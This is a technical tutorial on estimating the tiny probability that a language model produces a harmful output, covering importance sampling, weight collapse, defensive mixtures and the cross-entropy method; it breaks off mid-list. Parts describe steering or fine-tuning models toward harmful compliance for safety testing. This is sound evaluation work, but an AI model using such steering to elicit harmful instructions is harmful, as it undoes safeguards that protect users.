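# Estimating rare language model outputs with steered proposals: bias, variance and when to trust the result

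## What is being estimated, and why plain sampling is not enough

A language model generates text partly by chance. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The same question can therefore get a refusal on almost every try and, very rarely, dangerous instructions. Rare-event estimation for language models means estimating the very small probability that a particular model, answering a particular prompt, produces an output with some property of interest. Most of the demand for these estimates comes from safety testing, where the property is usually a kind of harm that training has made uncommon but not eliminated.

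Sampling many outputs and counting how often the event occurs fails when its probability is small, so researchers have turned to an older technique. Engineers and statisticians developed it for events such as lost network packets, particles penetrating a nuclear shield and insurers becoming insolvent. The technique is to alter the system so that the event happens often, sample from the altered system, and correct the result for the change.

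### The target model, the event and the judge

The target model is the model whose behavior is in question, together with its prompt and its sampling settings. The main setting is the temperature, a number that sharpens the next-token probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high. A new prompt or a new temperature makes a new target model. Write p for its distribution over outputs. An output y of L tokens has the probability

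p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}),

where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the prefix, meaning the part of the output that precedes it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 make an output of probability 0.001. Over a few hundred tokens the product becomes minute even for perfectly ordinary text, so the improbability of a single output is of no interest in itself. What matters is the event E, a yes-or-no property that many different outputs share, and its probability μ, the sum of p(y) over every output y that has the property.

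That sum has too many terms to compute directly, so it has to be estimated by sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-2 Small, a 2019-era model with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which makes about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of only ten tokens.

A judge, often itself a language model, decides which outputs count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that grades the harmfulness of a response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts grades of 0.75 and above. Yang and colleagues mostly use events that can be checked without judgment, such as whether a given token appears anywhere in the output. The difference matters because μ is the probability that the judge flags an output, and a judge can be wrong. Suppose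 the true rate of harm is 10⁻⁶ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. Then μ is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true rate, and better sampling would make the estimate of μ more precise without correcting the judge's errors.

### Chance over outputs and chance over prompts

With the prompt fixed, all the randomness in μ comes from the model's sampling. Users send different prompts, which adds a second source of randomness. A failure rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt fails once in a million tries, or that one prompt in a million fails every time. Repeated sampling from an ordinary prompt would eventually reveal the failure in the first case, but never in the second.

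Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, connect the two levels. They use the name "elicitation probability" for the chance that a given query produces the behavior, which is μ for that query. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

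A few queries can dominate this expression. Suppose that out of 1,000 queries, 999 each have a 10⁻⁹ probability of producing a bad output and one has a probability of 10⁻². The chance of at least one bad output is about 1%, and almost all of that comes from the one query. The average probability per query is 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the value for a typical query. An evaluator who measured μ exactly for one typical query would therefore learn very little about the whole set.

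A prompt can look ordinary and still be dangerous. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful query, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate of μ therefore applies only to one exact prompt, so a claim about deployment requires many such estimates and a defensible account of what users send.

### Why one in a million matters

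If a service answers a billion queries a day and each has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of producing the event, the event happens about 1,000 times a day. This volume is realistic. OpenAI (2025) reported that users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, which would mean more than 2,500 events at the same rate. Angell and colleagues give a smaller case of a million queries a day. The expected number is then one event a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is about 63%, because some days have none and others have several.

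Evaluation sets, by contrast, typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, according to Jones and colleagues. A test that draws 1,000 outputs from a model with μ = 10⁻⁶ will find no failures 999 times in 1,000. The developer could run the test correctly, see no failure, release the model, and have one occur within minutes.

### The cost of plain sampling

Plain sampling, also known as naive or crude Monte Carlo, draws N outputs from the target model and divides the number of events by N. The result is an estimate of μ, and the rule that produces it is an estimator. Estimates vary from run to run, so we judge an estimator by its bias and variance. Bias is the difference between the average estimate over all possible runs and the true μ. Variance is the average squared distance of individual estimates from their average. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance of estimates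 from the true μ, equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

Plain sampling has no bias, whatever N is. Its variance is μ(1 − μ)/N, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. For rare events the useful measure is the relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by μ: being off by 10⁻⁵ is a modest error when μ is 10⁻⁴ and makes the estimate worthless when μ is 10⁻⁹. For plain sampling it comes to

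√((1 − μ)/(Nμ)) ≈ 1/√(Nμ).

Nμ is the expected number of events in the sample, so relative precision depends on how many events occur and hardly at all on how many outputs the evaluator draws to find them. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 events.

| μ | Outputs for a 10% relative standard error | Chance that 10,000 outputs contain no event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻² | about 10⁴ | practically zero |
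| 10⁻⁴ | about 10⁶ | 37% |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 10⁸ | 99% |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 10¹¹ | 99.999% |

At 1,000 outputs a second, sampling from one prompt takes 17 minutes for the million outputs needed when μ = 10⁻⁴, and more than three years for the 10¹¹ needed when μ = 10⁻⁹. Judging the outputs takes additional time.

Published figures for the required sample size differ because they are based on different levels of precision. *Variance Reduction Techniques in Monte Carlo Methods* (Kleijnen, Ridder and Rubinstein, 2010) requires the estimate to fall within 10% of the truth with 95% confidence, which takes about 385/μ samples, nearly four times the numbers in the table. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives about 10⁶ samples for an event with probability near 10⁻⁵. That yields about ten events and a relative standard error of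 roughly 32%, enough to get the order of magnitude right.

If no event occurs in the sample, the estimate and its estimated variance are both zero. Rubino and Tuffin (2009) warn in *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods and Rare Event Simulation* that the textbook confidence interval then shrinks to the single point zero. A more careful approach is to report an upper bound. Zero events in N outputs rule out, with 95% confidence, any μ above about 3/N. For 10,000 outputs that bound is 3 × 10⁻⁴, which at a billion queries a day still allows 300,000 events a day.

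A better estimator therefore has to lower the variance for the same work, counting computing time as well as the number of samples. Kleijnen and colleagues multiply the variance by the computing time and prefer the estimator with the smaller product. Computing time matters for language models because a method may have to train a second model or run two models on every output.

### Steering, and why the steered rate is not the answer

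Steering means changing the model's computation during generation so that some outputs become more likely. Evaluators usually do this by changing the activations, the logits or the weights. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Logits are the scores that the last layer produces, one for every token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns them into probabilities. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine what each layer does.

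The simplest method is to steer the logits by adding a constant to the scores of chosen tokens. To steer the activations, the evaluator adds a vector to them at some layer while the model writes. Angell and colleagues use the difference between the average activations on unsafe and safe examples, and they can scale this vector to set the steering strength. To steer through the weights, the evaluator trains an altered copy of the model until the event becomes common. This takes the most compute, but Yang and colleagues argue that it also allows the most flexible changes, because adding a fixed vector to the activations does not change the model's own transformations.

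The altered model can produce in a few hundred samples an event that the target model produces once in a million, but its event rate is not an estimate of μ, because that rate also depends on the steering strength. Suppose the event is that the next token is a particular word, with a true probability of 0.001. Adding 5 to that word's logit multiplies its odds by about 148 and raises its probability to 13%. Adding 10 raises it to 96%, although the target model is unchanged. To recover μ, the evaluator has to multiply each hit by the ratio of the word's probability under the target model to its probability under the steered one (its importance weight), which gives 0.001 on average at either strength.

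With whole outputs, the ratio differs from one output to the next, and the steered model may also produce the event in different ways than the target model does. For example, a target model that complies with a harmful request once in a million tries might nearly always write a long disclaimer before complying, while its steered version goes straight to the instructions. Sampling the steered version would then produce many examples of compliance, but few that resemble how the target model usually complies.

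The same caution applies to red teaming, the practice of searching for prompts that make a model fail. One bad output proves that μ is above zero for that prompt, but not whether it is 10⁻² or 10⁻⁹. Yang and colleagues and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) both make this point about failure search in general.

### Right on average, wrong in nearly every run

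Unbiasedness is a weak guarantee for rare events. Suppose we use plain sampling with μ = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000. In 99% of runs the event never occurs and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others it occurs exactly once, and the estimate is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The average over all runs is exactly 10⁻⁶, so the estimator is unbiased, but no single run can come close to that value because every estimate is a multiple of 10⁻⁴.

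An estimate of zero from a small sample looks suspicious, but sampling from an altered system can fail without any such sign. Rubino and Tuffin give an example from reliability engineering. A machine has four components, two each of two kinds, and can break down by two main routes that are about equally probable. The altered simulation makes component failures frequent but keeps the proportions between the kinds, so one of the two routes stays rare. The true probability is 2 × 10⁻¹², but a run of 10,000 simulated histories gave an estimate of 9.95 × 10⁻¹³, almost exactly half, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.80 × 10⁻¹³ to 1.01 × 10⁻¹². The estimator is still unbiased, because in the rare run that includes the neglected route, a single history has an enormous weight and makes the estimate far too high, which offsets the low estimates on average. The other runs give about half the true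 probability, with an error bar of a few percent.

Language models are prone to the same failure, because an output can reach an event by far more routes than a four-component machine can. Yang and colleagues describe the resulting estimates as highly skewed. Most runs can land near or below μ, while a very few overshoot it by orders of magnitude. The average of many runs may then depend on overshoots too rare to appear in the number of runs an evaluator can carry out.

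## Importance sampling and the collapse of weights: theory up to 2018

Importance sampling means sampling from an altered system and correcting for the change. In *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, Hesterberg (1995) traces its first use to reduce variance to Kahn's 1950 work on nuclear shielding. The samples are drawn from a distribution called the proposal, q, which for a language model is usually a steered version of the target model p.

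### The estimator

The evaluator draws N outputs from q and gives each one an importance weight,

w(y) = p(y)/q(y).

Importance weights have nothing to do with the weights that a model learns in training. The estimate of μ is the average of these weights over all N draws, with every output outside the event counted as zero:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ w(y) 1_E(y),

where the sum runs over the draws and 1_E(y) is 1 if y belongs to the event and 0 if it does not. If the proposal writes an event output 1,000 times as often as the target model does, each appearance of that output counts as a thousandth of a hit.

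To see that the estimator is unbiased, take the average value of a single term. Each output y contributes its chance of being drawn, q(y), times its value:

Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × 1_E(y) = Σ p(y) 1_E(y) = μ.

The q(y) cancels, so the average is μ for any amount of steering, provided q(y) is above zero for every event output that the target model can produce. If the proposal can never produce some of these outputs, the average falls short of μ by exactly their total probability under p. For outputs outside the event, q(y) can be zero.

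A steered language model normally meets this support condition because softmax gives every token a positive probability. The condition can fail when the sampling software discards unlikely tokens and the steering has pushed a needed token below the cutoff. Meeting the condition guarantees little in practice, because a proposal can satisfy it while giving an important output a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is too low for an evaluator ever to see that output.

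The calculation also requires the exact values of p(y) and q(y) for every hit, so the evaluator has to run both models over the text and multiply their per-token probabilities. If either distribution is known only up to a constant, the evaluator usually divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which introduces some bias.

### The zero-variance proposal

The estimator would have no variance at all if every draw contributed the same amount. That happens when the proposal is the target model conditioned on the event:

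q*(y) = p(y | E) = p(y)/μ for outputs in the event, and 0 for all others.

Every draw from q* is a hit with weight p(y) ÷ (p(y)/μ) = μ, so one draw would give the exact answer. But writing down q* requires μ, the number the evaluator is looking for.

It is still useful to know what q* would do token by token. Let g(prefix) be the probability that the target model, continuing from that prefix, ends up producing the event. Then q* chooses the next token with probability

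p(token | prefix) × g(prefix + token)/g(prefix).

Perfect steering would therefore multiply each token's probability by the factor by which that token changes the chance of the event. Yang and colleagues point out that calculating g exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and that g for the empty prefix is μ.

Practical steering can only approximate q*, which always produces the event. q* also raises the probability of every output in the event by the same factor, 1/μ, so these outputs keep the relative probabilities they have under the target model. Steering methods are much better at making the event frequent than at preserving these relative probabilities.

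### Splitting the variance

The variance of the estimator separates into a part for each of these two requirements. Let r be the event rate under the proposal, and let V be the relative variance of a single draw, meaning its variance divided by μ². With N draws, the relative standard error is √(V/N). From the definition of variance,

V = (1/μ²) Σ p(y)²/q(y) − 1,

with the sum over event outputs only. Inside the event, p(y) = μ q*(y) and q(y) = r q(y | E). Substituting both gives

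V = (1/r) Σ q*(y)²/q(y | E) − 1.

The remaining sum equals 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence between q* and the proposal's own distribution within the event. It is the average, over hits from the proposal, of the squared difference between q*(y)/q(y | E) and 1. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows with the square of the ratio when they do not. The result is

V = (1 − r)/r + χ²(q* ‖ q(· | E))/r.

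Yang and colleagues (2026) use this form and call the two terms event scarcity and weight dispersion.

Plain sampling has r = μ and χ² = 0, so all of its variance comes from how rarely it produces the event, and V is about 1/μ. A proposal that produced the event half the time and preserved the relative probabilities of all routes to it would have V = 1. It would need 100 draws for a relative standard error of 10%, whether μ was 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁹. Real proposals have a higher V mostly because their χ² is above zero.

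### Two routes to the event

In this example, the target model can reach an event by two outputs, A and B, with p(A) = 10⁻⁵ and p(B) = 9 × 10⁻⁵. The true μ is therefore 10⁻⁴, and B accounts for 90% of it. (A and B could also be two large groups of outputs, provided that p/q is constant within each group.) The steered proposal samples A often but almost never samples B, with q(A) = 0.5 and q(B) = 10⁻⁶, which makes B 90 times rarer than under the target model.

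The weights are 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ for A and 9 × 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 90 for B. The estimator is unbiased, since 0.5 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ × 90 = 10⁻⁴.

If the evaluator draws 500 outputs, the chance that B appears among them is about 500 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 2,000. When B doesn't appear, around 250 draws are A and the rest are misses, so the estimate is close to 250 × 2 × 10⁻⁵/500 = 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too low. The ordinary standard error computed from such a run is about 4.5% of the estimate. If B does appear, the estimate is about 0.18, which is 1,800 times too high. These errors cancel on average over many runs.

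The variance formula leads to the same conclusion. The event rate r under the steered proposal is almost exactly one half, so scarcity contributes only 1 to V. But χ² is about 405,000, which brings V to about 810,000, compared with 9,999 for plain sampling. The steered proposal produces the event 5,000 times as often as the target model does, but its variance is 81 times that of plain sampling.

Steering harder toward A would not help. If q(A) rose from 0.5 to 0.99, scarcity would fall from 1 to 0.01, but V would stay near 810,000 because q(B) would not have changed. The event rate is easy to measure, but in this example it has almost no bearing on whether the estimate is right.

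### Effective sample size

When a few draws carry most of the weight, an average over thousands of draws can be no more precise than an average over a handful. The usual measure of this weight degeneracy is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)²/Σ w².

The ESS is N if all N weights are equal and 1 if one draw has all the weight. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, derives the formula by asking how many equally weighted observations would give an average with the same variance as the weighted average. The derivation treats the weights as fixed, but Owen cautions that in importance sampling they depend on the same draws as the quantity being averaged.

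For a rare event, the ESS computed over the hits alone is more relevant, because the weights of misses don't enter the estimate of μ. As the number of draws grows, this in-event ESS divided by the number of hits approaches 1/(1 + χ²). *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how ESS relates to the chi-square divergence in general, and uses 1 + χ² to set both necessary and sufficient sample sizes for estimating averages of bounded quantities.

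In the two-route example, the limiting value is about one in 405,000. Yet 1,999 runs in 2,000 contain only A, and since every A has the same weight, the in-event ESS in those runs equals the number of hits, which is its maximum. The ESS measures unevenness only among the sampled weights, and these runs never sample the weight of 90 that ruins the estimator. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in a toy simulation with a lopsided proposal. Most batches missed the neglected side of the event, so the χ² calculated from a batch was usually far below the true one. Hesterberg warned in 1995 that unbounded weights may be impossible to diagnose from the observed ones when no draw comes from the underrepresented region.

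### When the textbook proposal is worse than no proposal

Classical work on rare events relies heavily on exponential tilting, which multiplies p by a factor that grows exponentially with some score and then rescales the result to sum to 1. Adding a constant to a token's logit is a one-token version of this. Designers can choose how far to tilt using large deviations theory, the mathematics of how unlikely events come about. As an event becomes rarer, nearly all of its probability usually concentrates around its single most likely form, so the standard choice is to tilt until that form becomes typical.

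Glasserman and Wang (1997), in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities*, constructed cases in which proposals chosen on this principle provably fail. As the event gets rarer, the variance in some cases shrinks more slowly than that of plain sampling, and in others it grows or is infinite. In every example, the event can occur in more than one way, and the leading-order theory leaves out the less likely ways.

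A simple example shows how this happens. Let z be a standard normal variable and let the event be z ≥ 4 or z ≤ −4.5. The upper tail has probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the lower tail 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so μ is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The standard tilt moves the mean from 0 to 4. Half of the draws then land in the upper tail, with small and fairly even weights. But the weight at z is exp(8 − 4z), which is about 2 × 10¹¹ at z = −4.5. The lower tail adds e¹⁶ × 0.31, or 2.7 million, to the variance of a single draw, compared with a total variance of only 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ under plain sampling. Moving both thresholds outward makes the tilted variance even larger.

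No one would observe this variance in practice, because the tilted distribution reaches the lower tail only about once in 10¹⁷ draws. Every practical run therefore returns 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 10% too low. That error is tolerable for most purposes, even though the variance is nearly 80 billion times that of plain sampling. In the two-route example, the variance is far less extreme, but a typical run is off by a factor of ten. The error of a typical run depends on how much of μ comes from routes the proposal undersamples, and the variance also depends on how severely it undersamples them.

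Importance sampling can lose accuracy as an event gets rarer, even when the event has a single dominant form. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) studied systems driven by random noise, where the event gets rarer as the noise strength ε decreases. They proved that the standard tilt's relative error at a fixed sample size still grows in proportion to ε^(−1/4). That growth is slow, and in their test problem the tilt far outperformed plain sampling at probabilities as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³. But the result depends on smoothness and on a unique most likely form of the event, which are not guaranteed for harmful answers from a language model. They note that the tilt can do worse than plain sampling if that form is not truly dominant.

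### Why long outputs make weights collapse

Neglected routes are one cause of extreme weights. Steering many random choices is another, because each altered choice multiplies the weight by another factor.

Owen gives an example with only ten choices. A software project consists of ten tasks with random, exponentially distributed durations. It takes about 18 days on average, and the event is that it takes more than 70. Plain sampling produced this event twice in 10,000 simulated projects. Owen first made every task four times as long on average, which gave an ESS of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, with a single draw holding 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, worked far better. With 200,000 draws it gave a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a standard error of about 1% and an ESS of roughly 7,470, and it cut the variance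 by a factor of about 1,200 compared with plain sampling. Lengthening the other six tasks had mostly added noise to the weights. (The two hits from plain sampling would have suggested 2 × 10⁻⁴, six times too high.)

A language model makes a random choice at every token. The logarithm of the weight is a sum with one term per token,

ln w(y) = Σ ln [p(token | prefix)/q(token | prefix)],

so its variance tends to grow with the length of the output. Suppose each token adds 0.05. This is mild steering: the two models typically differ by about a quarter or less in the probability of the token that was chosen. Suppose also that ln w is roughly normal, as sums of many small terms tend to be, and write s² for its total variance. The average weight under q has to be 1, which forces the mean of ln w to be −s²/2. The average squared weight is then exp(s²), and the ESS as a share of the draws approaches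 exp(−s²).

| Tokens | Variance of ln w | ESS as a share of draws | Draws needed for an ESS of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.5 | 61% | about 160 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8% | about 1,200 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.7% | about 15,000 |
| 200 | 10 | 0.005% | about 2.2 million |
| 500 | 25 | 0.000000001% | about 7 × 10¹² |

At 200 tokens, the median weight is 0.007 although the average is 1, and the heaviest 1 in 1,300 or so draws account for half of the total weight. A run of a few hundred draws usually contains none of these, so its estimate is usually too low. This can happen even if the proposal treats every kind of event output alike, because small random differences accumulate.

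The same arithmetic applies within the event, with 1 + χ² in place of the average squared weight, and it allows a rough comparison of length with rarity. If a steered model produces the event half the time, and its hits are 200 tokens long with a log-weight variance of 10, V is about 44,000. Plain sampling has V = 10,000 when μ is 10⁻⁴, so steering is about four times worse. When μ is 10⁻⁹, plain sampling has V = 10⁹, and the same steering is more than 20,000 times better. These figures illustrate the scale of the problem but are not predictions, because real log-weights need not be normal and the terms for successive tokens need not be independent. They do suggest a way to limit the variance, similar to Owen's. If the steering stops once the output is on course for the event, every later token has a ratio of exactly 1 and adds nothing to the variance.

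Weather forecasters encountered this collapse in particle filters, which simulate many possible states of the atmosphere (the particles) and weight each one by how well it fits the latest observations. The fit is a product over many measurements. Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, showed that the largest weight's share of the total tends to 1 as the number of dimensions grows, unless the number of particles grows extremely fast. For normal distributions, the collapse occurs whenever the logarithm of the number of particles grows more slowly than the dimension. Under weaker assumptions, they proved it only when the logarithm grows more slowly than the cube root of the dimension. *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions* (2008) later proved their conjectures rigorously.

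Bengtsson and colleagues increased the number of particles with the dimension in their simulations, from 316 in 10 dimensions to 100,000 in 100 dimensions, but the largest weight still moved toward 1. Other researchers had hoped that measurement errors with heavier tails would prevent the collapse. Bengtsson and colleagues tested errors from the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, with up to 3.2 million particles in 400 dimensions, and found that they only slowed it.

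The variance of the log-weight carries over from weather forecasting to language models, even though a token is not equivalent to a weather measurement. According to *Conditions for successful data assimilation* (2013), Snyder and colleagues (2008) found that the number of particles needed grows exponentially with that variance. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains why a single draw dominates the weights. If the log-weights are normal with standard deviation s, the largest weight is exp(s × gap) times the next largest, where the gap between the top two of N standard normal draws is around 1/√(2 ln N). For 10,000 draws, the gap is about 0.23. A 2,000-token output with the same mild steering as in the table has s = 10, so the largest weight is roughly ten times the next largest.

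### How many samples are enough

Based on the variance, a relative standard error of 10% requires N = V/0.01 draws. This can be far more than needed, since the normal example with two tails has a very large variance but a typical error of 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, looked instead for the sample size at which the estimate is close to the truth in most runs.

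Their answer for rare events uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the proposal from q*,

D = Σ q*(y) ln [q*(y)/q(y)],

which is the average log-ratio over event outputs in the proportions in which the target model produces them. About exp(D) samples are both necessary and sufficient. More exactly, suppose N = exp(D + t) for some t ≥ 0. The average relative error is then at most

e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(ln(q*/q) > D + t/2).

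If instead N = exp(D − t), the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of μ is at most

e^(−t/2) + P(ln(q*/q) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both probabilities P refer to outputs drawn from q*. The bounds are of little use unless the log-ratio stays close to its average D for most event outputs. When it does, both probabilities become small once t exceeds a few times the log-ratio's typical spread, and the required sample size is exp(D) to within a factor set by that spread.

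Like the variance, D depends on both scarcity and mismatch. It is the sum of ln(1/r), which measures scarcity, and the KL divergence between q* and the proposal's distribution within the event, which measures mismatch. Plain sampling has r = μ and no mismatch, so exp(D) = 1/μ, the number of draws that yields one hit on average.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference from variance by reweighting sequences of 100 fair coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give a sample size of about 3,700 based on exp(D) and about 2.8 million based on the variance. The 200-token outputs in the table show a similar gap. The log-ratio within the event averages 5, so the required number of hits is about 150 based on D and 22,000 based on the variance. However, the log-ratio has a spread of about 3.2, which corresponds to a factor of 24, so the theorem leaves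 a wide range of sample sizes open.

Its constants are also too loose for planning an experiment, as Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge. Owen calculated that their closely related theorem for self-normalized estimates requires more than 6.55 × 10¹² × exp(D) samples to guarantee success with 95% confidence. The result is useful because it shows that the required sample size grows exponentially with D, so lowering D by 7 reduces it by a factor of about 1,000.

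In the two-route example, D is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/10⁻⁶), or about 12.2, and exp(D) is about 195,000. For a run of 500 draws, the lower bound limits the chance of reaching half of μ to 25%, which is correct but loose, as the actual chance is 0.05%. The upper side is a worse guide, because at 195,000 draws 82% of runs still contain no B and return about 10⁻⁵. It takes about a million draws to expect a single B. The bound is not tight because the log-ratio takes only two values, −1.6 for A and 13.7 for B, and their average, D, is not close enough to either. The condition fails for events like this one, which have several routes that the proposal covers unequally.

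A more basic obstacle to using D as a stopping rule is that D is an average over q*, which the evaluator does not know. An estimate of D from the proposal's draws would miss B for the same reason that the estimate of μ does. Chatterjee and Diaconis expected this, and they also proved that the variance computed from the draws cannot reliably test convergence. They suggest using D earlier, to choose the proposal that minimizes it.

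### Defensive mixtures

In 1983, Bratley, Fox and Schrage had called importance sampling in many dimensions "risky" because they saw no practical protection against a badly chosen proposal. Hesterberg's answer was the defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share α of the samples from the target distribution itself. For a language model, this means choosing a model separately for each output. With probability α the target model writes the whole output, and otherwise the steered model does. The resulting proposal is

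q_α(y) = α p(y) + (1 − α) q(y).

Since q_α(y) is at least α p(y), the weight p(y)/q_α(y) is at most 1/α. With α = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, regardless of output length or steering quality.

The evaluator must divide by q_α(y) for every output, no matter which model generated it. Dividing by the probability under the generating model alone gives higher variance, as Owen points out, and removes the cap on the weight. The evaluator must also mix the models at the level of whole outputs. Mixing their next-token probabilities at every step caps each token's ratio at 1/α, but with α = 0.1 the product over 200 tokens can be as large as 10²⁰⁰.

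The cap guarantees that V is at most 1/(αμ) − 1 for a defensive mixture, about 1/α times its value under plain sampling. Hesterberg generally used values of α between 0.1 and 0.5, and recommended fixing the number of outputs from each distribution in advance (for example, 50 target and 450 steered outputs in a run of 500) rather than leaving it to chance.

In the two-route example with α = 0.1, the proposal has q_α(A) = 0.45 and q_α(B) = 9.9 × 10⁻⁶. The weight of B falls from 90 to 9.1. V falls tenfold, from 810,000 to about 82,000, but is still eight times its value under plain sampling. The typical run hardly changes, because B now appears in only one in 200 runs of 500 draws, and the other 199 still give an estimate of about 10⁻⁵.

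Increasing α does not help much either. B accounts for 90% of μ and the steered model almost never produces it, so nearly all the information about B comes from draws from the target model. The best α is close to 1, and even that lowers the variance by only about 10% relative to plain sampling. The defensive mixture limits how bad the estimator can be, but it does not make up for a route that the steering has missed.

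Adding a second steered model that produces B would solve the problem. Suppose it writes B half the time and A almost never, and the mixture takes 10% of its draws from the target model and 45% from each steered model. Each route then has a probability of about 0.225 under the mixture.

| Proposal | Weight of A | Weight of B | V | Runs of 500 draws without B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target model (plain sampling) | 1 | 1 | 9,999 | 95.6% |
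| Steered toward A | 0.00002 | 90 | about 810,000 | 99.95% |
| The same, with a 10% target share | 0.000022 | 9.1 | about 82,000 | 99.5% |
| The same, plus a model steered toward B | 0.000044 | 0.0004 | 2.6 | practically none |

About 260 draws from the last mixture give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with a million under plain sampling.

Adding a poor component to a good one can increase the variance of the estimate. If the steered model were already nearly perfect, taking a tenth of the draws from the target model would do this. Owen and Zhou (2000) limit the increase with control variates, which are quantities whose true average is known and whose observed deviation from it can correct the estimate. Each component supplies one because its probabilities must sum to 1. With the best correction, the variance of the mixture is no greater than if the evaluator had used only the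 draws allotted to the best single component, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which component that is. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, add that equal shares are the safest choice but wasteful when there are many components, so they optimize the shares instead. The variance guarantee only compares the mixture with its individual components, so it offers little if none of them covers B well alone.

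Researchers have used mixtures to address the multiple-route problem. Chan and Lai (2007), in *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities*, used mixtures of tilted distributions to handle Glasserman and Wang's examples. Hesterberg's example was an electric utility deciding how much oil to store for a three-month winter. The chance of running out was about 0.003, and a shortage could build up in any month or combination of months. A mixture of the original distribution and one tilted distribution estimated that chance about 12 times as efficiently as plain sampling. Replacing the single tilt with seven, one for each combination of months, made the mixture 55 times as efficient as plain sampling. Hesterberg could specify all seven in advance because no other combinations were possible.

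## The cross-entropy method: learning a proposal from its own samples

An evaluator rarely knows all the routes to the event in advance, unlike Hesterberg with the utility's winter, and must decide how hard to steer even when a route is known. The cross-entropy method (CEM) learns the proposal from samples. It draws from a first proposal, keeps the draws closest to the event, fits a new proposal to them and repeats. Reuven Rubinstein, an operations researcher at the Technion in Israel, published a forerunner in 1997 that adjusted the proposal to minimize the estimator's variance. In 1999 he replaced the variance with KL divergence, which made each adjustment much simpler. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) is the standard presentation of the method.

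### The objective

The evaluator first chooses a family of possible proposals, such as all settings of a steering method. CEM then looks for the member q with the smallest KL divergence from the zero-variance proposal q*,

D(q* ‖ q) = Σ q*(y) ln q*(y) − Σ q*(y) ln q(y).

Only the second sum depends on q, so minimizing D means maximizing Σ q*(y) ln q(y). Since q*(y) is p(y)/μ inside the event and zero outside it, this sum equals

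(1/μ) Σ p(y) 1_E(y) ln q(y).

The unknown μ is now just a constant factor, and dropping it does not change which q is best. What remains is the average, under the target model, of the event indicator times ln q(y). Sampling from the target model would almost never produce a nonzero term, so CEM estimates this average by importance sampling as well. It draws y₁, …, y_N from the current proposal q_t, computes the weights w_t(y) = p(y)/q_t(y), and takes as its next proposal the q that maximizes

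(1/N) Σ w_t(yᵢ) 1_E(yᵢ) ln q(yᵢ).

Statisticians call this weighted maximum likelihood. For a language model, it is the ordinary training objective (the log-probability of example texts) with a weight on each text.

For simple families the maximum has a closed form. If an output is a series of independent coin flips, each with its own probability of heads, setting the derivative to zero gives

new probability for coin j = Σ w_t(yᵢ) 1_E(yᵢ) xᵢⱼ / Σ w_t(yᵢ) 1_E(yᵢ),

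where xᵢⱼ is 1 if coin j landed heads in draw i and 0 otherwise. This is the weighted share of hits in which the coin landed heads. Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, derive the same rule for choices with more than two outcomes.

### Reaching the event in stages

If no draw is a hit, every term of the objective is zero and all proposals score the same. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that the method may then never converge. According to de Boer and colleagues, fitting from the original distribution becomes difficult when μ is below about 10⁻⁵.

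The usual remedy requires a score S(y) that measures how close an output comes to the event, which occurs when the score reaches a level γ. The algorithm then works in rounds:

1. Draw N outputs from the current proposal (in the first round, the target distribution) and score them.
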